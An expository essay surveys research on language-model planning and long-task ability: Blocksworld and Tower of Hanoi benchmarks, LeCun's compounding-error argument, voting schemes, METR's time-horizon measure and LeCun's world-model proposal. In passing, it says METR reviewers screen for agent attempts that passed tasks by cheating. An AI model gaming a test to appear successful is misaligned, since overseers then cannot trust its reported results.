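In a Blocksworld problem, the solver must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The plan has four steps: lift C off A, put it on the table, pick up A, and stack it on B.

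Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University put such problems into *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. Its standard set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them, and the best model without reasoning training solved 62.6%.

The group also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps each problem's logic but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". A conventional planning program uses only the logic and scores the same on both versions. A language model that worked from the stated rules should also do about equally well on both, while one that relied on having read a lot about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised version. Models without reasoning training all scored below 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 reached only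 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

OpenAI's o1 did better than earlier models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview within about a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. With random strings as names it still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had solved none. But on 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. When the goal was impossible, it identified it as impossible 27% of the time and wrote a full plan 54% of the time. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

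Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, from block stacking to lift control. Some had up to 477 blocks or needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
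|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, beat the best conventional planner on the ordinary version and nearly matched it on the disguised one. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified the familiar domain behind the random strings, for example recognizing a problem as one about pushing boxes around a grid. It did this in four of the eight domains, where earlier practice may have helped it. But it solved seven fewer disguised problems than ordinary ones in those four domains, and also seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain the score.

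The conventional planners still have large advantages. They usually need seconds on a single processor core, and they remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan, which this test didn't require. In one domain involving planetary rovers, the best conventional planner solved 34 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

Results still vary from model to model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97% on four parts of PlanBench, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a planner attached it solved every problem in three of the four parts and over 90% in the fourth.

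Some researchers doubt that puzzles with scrambled names are a fair test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps meaningful names in its benchmark, on the grounds that scrambled names test symbol manipulation and not planning in natural language. That is reasonable for judging a product. But scrambled names were useful for the argument about architecture because they separated skill from familiar wording, and the best models now pass that test.

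Both optimists and breakthrough realists can explain the improvement. Corrêa and colleagues think the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from reasoning training, which fits the realists' account of o1. In 2024, Kambhampati's group had similarly distinguished earlier models, which retrieve approximately, from o1, which seemed to reason approximately. The optimists' prediction that failures would shrink with each generation has also held up fairly well. The results fit least well with the view that a transformer cannot plan.

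### Apple's Tower of Hanoi

The best-known planning test of 2025 came from Apple and included the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move n discs, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

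M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same, so a person who understands it could solve a stack of any height with enough patience.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a game of swapping red and blue checkers, and a river crossing with a small boat. They made each puzzle larger until the models failed. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight discs and then fell to zero. As the models approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed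 general problem-solving abilities.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Lawsen later called the reply a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus mocked the people who still circulated it. But the reply's three objections had already become the standard ones, and each should be judged separately.

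Lawsen argued that the models failed because they ran out of output space. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows at most 12 discs, and some models stopped early, writing that the list was getting too long. This can explain failures on very tall stacks, and Apple's team has since dropped those above 12 discs. But it cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the full answer needs only about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had trouble at around eight discs.

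The objection about the river crossing was correct. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple's team had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. Apple's team now restricts its analysis to fewer than six pairs and points out that the models it tested mostly failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. It suspects that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web.

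Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student's request to use software in an integration exam. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model without the tools that come with it.

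Chan is right if the question is whether AI can do economically valuable work, because an employer would let it use a computer. Apple's rule makes sense for studying what the model can do by itself. Shojaee and colleagues also doubted that a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. That doubt looks misplaced now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code.

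### LeCun's formula

A sudden collapse needn't mean that a model has reached the limit of its understanding. As with the ten-token answers that made abilities seem to emerge suddenly, a model that gets each move right with probability p gets n moves right with probability pⁿ, provided its errors are independent. For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
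|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time can go from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it with three more discs.

Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that the problem lies in the design of language models. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can reduce e, he wrote in posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably go wrong"), but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". An autoregressive model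 writes each token based on the ones before it, and LeCun concluded that researchers would have to abandon this method. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still held this view in September 2025, when he presented his alternative based on world models.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around. They asked how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. Setting pᴴ = 0.5 and solving for H gives

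H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

Let H be the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no errors. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, H is about 69 at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and 6,931 at p = 0.9999. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the run ten times longer. This is an important argument for the optimists, because the scaling laws predict only small reductions in error. If most valuable work consists of long tasks, small reductions may matter a great deal.

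LeCun's version and this one are the same equation, so they don't contradict each other. A model with a fixed error rate above zero will fail at a long enough task, but lowering the error rate enough will let it finish a task of any given length. No job requires an infinite number of steps, so the formula alone cannot show that language models will never reach AGI.

### Models that see their own mistakes

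Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models follow the formula. They designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so that errors could come only from carrying out the steps. The model gets a list of many common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (37) and the second is "river" (−12), the correct totals are 37 and then 25.

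Apart from the smallest models, nearly every model tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run by turn 15. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the task needed no extra knowledge, which supports the case for scale.

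The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. The models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

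Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but reasoning did. Qwen3's reasoning versions were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reasoning training rewards success at the task rather than predicting likely text, or because the software deletes the earlier reasoning, so the model works out each turn anew. The experiment supports the realists on this point, since more scale alone would not have fixed the problem, though companies had already found the fix.

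In a final test, the models received many words at once and had to return the correct total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. This may overstate its reliability, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

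GPT-5 has also produced long plans in which the order of the steps does matter. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, it wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift-control problem, which is more steps than a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi needs.

### Where independence fails

LeCun admitted in a 2024 interview that independence of errors is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The effect that Sinha and colleagues found makes real models perform worse than the formula predicts, but other departures from independence make them perform better.

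*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. The rest, such as the second half of a common phrase, are easy to predict. If 1,000 tokens include 50 that depend on distant context, each with a 1% error rate, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. LeCun's formula, with a 1% error rate for every token, gives 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled their model from other people's findings and have not measured all its parts together, so it shows only that accuracy could decay much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts.

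The formula also assumes that a mistake is final. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but argues that the question is whether trained models with access to a checker can recover from errors. A reasoning model can notice and correct a wrong line before giving its answer. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps correctly instead of 69.

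Engineers can also add error correction from outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, in a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model never sees a long record of earlier mistakes. The system asks for the same move several times, throws away answers that are too long or badly formatted, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

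1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each move has probability p = 0.99 of being correct and there is no voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance of a perfect run is about 34%, and with a four-vote lead it is about 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. Phone networks and computer memory deal with unreliable parts in a similar way. LeCun's exponential decay still applies to a single uncorrected run, but voting can correct errors at each step.

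Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors are rare and spread fairly evenly over the steps. In Apple's checkers puzzle, where red and blue pieces have to swap sides, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors were concentrated in a few steps. Most steps caused almost no errors, but with 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time, typically by writing one piece too many in a long row of identical ones. On such a step, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

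To correct errors, Pushkin and Abbé have the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagree. A mistake often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The system also compares forecasts from the current position with forecasts from the previous one. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move puzzle with 17 pieces of each colour in 80% of runs. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so a second model might also catch many of the first one's errors.

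In these systems, people do the planning. Both sets of prompts contained the solution strategy, and the researchers had already divided the puzzle into steps, with a complete description of the position at each one. GPT-4.1-mini could carry out a million moves with that help, while the larger GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 planning problems. Few jobs come already divided in this way, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division by itself.

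## METR's measure of the length of task AI can finish

METR, the evaluation organisation that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, gives an AI system the instructions for a whole job, such as training a small classifier, and lets it work alone, without dividing the job into steps for it. METR then reports how long a job the system can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its chart of these lengths is now the optimists' best-known evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, quotes the *AI 2027* team as calling the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

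### From timed people to a time horizon

METR sets the length of a task by timing people who attempt it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the usual number of attempts at about four per task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

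The AI system then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating. The time the AI takes doesn't count, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

Last, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success p on a task that takes people time t:

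ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has even odds on four-hour tasks and that its odds halve whenever the length doubles:

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
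| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. It has a 99% chance of success (odds of 99 to 1) only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, though many employers would care about them most. METR (2026) estimated in a January research note that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of the tasks.

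Near its 50% horizon, a model often succeeds every time on some tasks and fails every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of the tasks and failed in every attempt on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% that independent draws from the curve would give. An agent that has failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on a second try than the curve suggests.

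### The first chart and its revision

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when the best model was GPT-2. METR's companion post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), argued that length matters because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for each one.

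Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. These drops came from the new tasks rather than from new models. The early versions of GPT-4 did worse on them than before and GPT-5 did better, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

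These are some of the horizons from the revised test:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
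| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway there, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

That last interval is wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. The horizons in the first five rows date from January, so they may be slightly too high. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

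### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded with a harder test, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than anything in the original collection, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

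The reported doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to a tenfold increase every year, compared with a 3.3-fold increase under the old seven-month trend. But 3.6 months lies between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence that growth accelerated further during 2026.

To see what such a rate implies, start with a model whose horizon is 40 hours, a working week. The time it takes for the best horizon to grow from H₁ to H₂ is

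doubling time × log₂(H₂ / H₁).

A working month is about 160 hours, four times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from week-long to month-long tasks takes two doublings, or 7.2 months. Going from a week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | From a week to a month | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 13 months | 36 months |
| 131 days (since 2023, January estimate) | 9 months | 24 months |
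| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 7 months | 20 months |
| 89 days (since 2024, January estimate) | 6 months | 17 months |

Because growth is exponential, an error in any one horizon has a fairly small effect on these dates. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that range covers only 13 months of growth. The growth rate matters more, and it has held up well when tested. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

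The horizons themselves moved much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR biased the timings by giving harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than METR recorded, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

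It is harder to say what a horizon of a month would mean. The people METR times start each task with no knowledge of the project, so METR measures how long the task takes a newcomer. Its tasks are also self-contained, and METR pointed out in January that most work that takes people months involves working with others. A model with a 160-hour horizon could, about half the time, complete a precisely specified software job that would take a new contractor a month. Many companies would pay a good deal for that, but it is still much less than doing an employee's job for a month, which includes working out what needs to be done.

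### Designing evaluations and judging philosophy

The November update also tested that less tidy work. Some of its tasks require the kind of judgement that automated AI research would need, and people have to assess the results.

In one of them, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. METR rates the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Newsroom America reports both ratings but also says that METR's employees did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. That claim fits the ratings only if a design can clear METR's bar without its staff finding it useful. It is safer to rely on METR's own wording, which describes a clear improvement to a barely acceptable level.

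In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This skill matters in AI research because researchers often have to judge whether an argument is good before an experiment can settle it, for instance when they choose what to work on for the next year.

Neither task yields a time horizon. Fitting the curve requires pass-or-fail results on many tasks of known length, and two ratings a year apart can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Kapoor, who with Bommasani and Narayanan described the wide gap between verifiable and open-ended work, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

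METR had seen signs of the gap before. In its first study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole product instead of running automatic tests on it. A separate trial at Epoch AI found similar signs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

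### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Every tenfold increase in task length takes up the same height on METR's chart. In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂(t)), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls, and fitted its shape to the results.

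The curve f was nearly straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

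This mainly changes the older part of the chart. The estimates that moved most were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those from GPT-4 to the last models before reasoning training. A small improvement could take a model from 2 minutes to 15, so the chart exaggerates the progress of those years. Between one hour and 12 hours, each doubling of the horizon does seem to require roughly the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

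Their model also estimates each AI's ability directly, before any conversion into minutes and hours. When they rescaled those estimates to fit METR's chart, the results matched METR's points almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability at software tasks well but use the wrong unit on its vertical axis.

The extrapolation to a month depends on the shape of f beyond about 30 hours, where the data end. Nothing guarantees that f stays straight, and a straight-line forecast would miss a change in its slope. If difficulty flattens out again somewhere past a week, models may jump from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take years with little real improvement. If it steepens, horizons could stall while the models keep getting better.

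Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted little about AI's success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is the most serious limit for a debate about AGI, since the definition covers economically valuable work in general. A doubling time for software cannot be applied to jobs where a two-hour task may be no harder for the model than a ten-minute one.

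*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, takes the objection further. It argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that a thermometer does, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" both depend on the choice of scale. If that is right, sceptics can't cite a flattening curve as evidence, nor can optimists cite a rising one. The counts behind the curves are more reliable, because they depend only on whether an agent finished each task.

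### Checking Naam's comparison

OpenAI and Google have started to publish such counts for their internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with estimates from METR's trend. At 80% success, the trend estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam estimates the longer horizon in each ratio from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. The ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the estimates for the models the companies were using. For the best model as of 1 September, the estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

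Naam's data for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates from it, for research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

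Two points are enough to draw METR's curve for each month. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the curves give:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

So Naam's 12 minutes is about right, and growth at 80% does look very slow. At 50%, however, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's rate. Agents got much better at long jobs without becoming dependable on short ones, and Naam's choice of 80% shows only their lack of dependability. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better tasks for the agents.

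Differences in measurement account for some of the gap. An employee who knows the code can do in 20 minutes a job that takes the newcomers METR uses much longer, so the same job may count as short at OpenAI and longer at METR. Real requests also include some that nobody could fulfil, whereas METR designs its tasks to be well specified. Naam lists this objection among the criticisms of the post. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can never have an 80% horizon.

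These differences probably don't explain a factor of 33. OpenAI reported that its models do less well on work its employees assign than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. Its statements have also given very different impressions. On 6 September, another report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". A month later, its agents finished about a third of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Anyone who planned a research team around the first statement would have expected far too much of the agents. Both statements can still be true, because an agent that usually fails at a day's work may complete some longer jobs.

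### A delay or a missing ability

An optimist can treat the gap as a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if internal horizons grew at METR's rate, agents at work would be 18 months behind the benchmark. The optimist can also explain the growth without any new idea, since Sinha and colleagues showed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen a run. The pace may also rise. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) recounts METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. OpenAI's 50% figures fit this view fairly well. Its 80% figures don't, because that horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, which is too slow to catch up.

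Breakthrough realists would question whether the growth extends beyond certain kinds of task. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reasoning training. On this reading, that training explains both the fast growth on METR's software tasks and the weaker results on judgement. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. It put growth at tenfold a year, and METR's November figure is the same, so growth had not slowed by then. The evaluation-design task is better evidence for the realists, but part of it counts against them. Models did poorly where no program could mark their work, yet within a year they moved from clearly below the bar to just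 above it, without any publicly known change of architecture.

Architectural sceptics have the most trouble explaining how AI completes such long tasks. If errors accumulated as LeCun argued, horizons should have stopped growing at some length, but they rose from minutes to half a day in three years. The sceptics did predict brittleness, and an agent that finishes a third of day-long tasks but fails one in five that take a quarter of an hour is brittle by any ordinary standard. They also expected this brittleness to persist however large the models became. The 80% horizon on real work is the best measure for testing that claim, and a few more reports like OpenAI's would show whether it stays near a quarter of an hour or begins to double as the 50% horizon has.

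## LeCun's proposal to replace language models with world models

Most architectural sceptics focus on the flaws of language models, but Yann LeCun has also proposed a detailed replacement. His system would learn how the world behaves, largely by watching video, and choose its actions by predicting their results. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) set out the design five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build it at a new company, AMI, which had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

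LeCun starts with how little practice people need to learn a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning to learn that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. He argues that the teenager already has a world model and can predict the skid without trying it.

### The six modules

The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world from sensors, and a world model predicts how that state would change after a given action. A cost module gives every state a number, with higher numbers for worse states. Designers fix part of this cost in advance, much as evolution fixed pain and hunger, and the rest comes from a network that learns to predict future costs. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the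 other modules to the current task.

To act, the system tries out a sequence of actions in the world model, computes the cost of the predicted outcome, and changes the sequence until the cost is low. It carries out the first action and then plans again. Engineers have controlled machines this way since the 1950s, usually with a handwritten model, but LeCun wants the system to learn the model from data.

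Important parts of the design are still unspecified. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious module because he doesn't say how it would learn to split a complex task into subgoals. He expected the whole project to take many years.

### Predicting representations

LeCun objects mainly to what language models predict. A language model can represent uncertainty about the next token by giving every token in its finite vocabulary a probability. This doesn't work for video, because nobody can list every possible next frame. A system that predicts pixels also has to deal with ripples on a pond and leaves in the wind, which are impossible to predict in detail and rarely matter. LeCun proposes predicting a summary of the next frame, called a representation, that leaves out such details.

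He calls the method a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A training step goes like this:

1. The software takes two related pieces of data, x and y, such as a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road and a clip of the same car a few seconds later.
2. One neural network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, s_x. A second encoder turns y into s_y. Ideally these numbers capture the car's position, direction and speed, and ignore the trees.
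3. A third network, the predictor, estimates s_y from s_x. It can take an extra input, z, for anything that x doesn't reveal, such as whether the car turns left or right.
4. The software measures the distance D between the estimate and s_y, and adjusts the networks to reduce it:

loss = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)).

Suppose the representation of a rolling ball is just its position and speed. If s_x is (2, 3), the predictor might estimate (5, 3). If s_y turns out to be (5.5, 3), the loss is 0.5. The system can make and score this prediction without drawing the ball.

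### How representations collapse

This loss falls to zero if both encoders output zeros for every clip, because the predictor is then always right. But the representations contain no information, a failure researchers call collapse. Next-token prediction avoids it because the right answer is a token in the text, which training cannot change, whereas training a JEPA changes the answer as well as the prediction.

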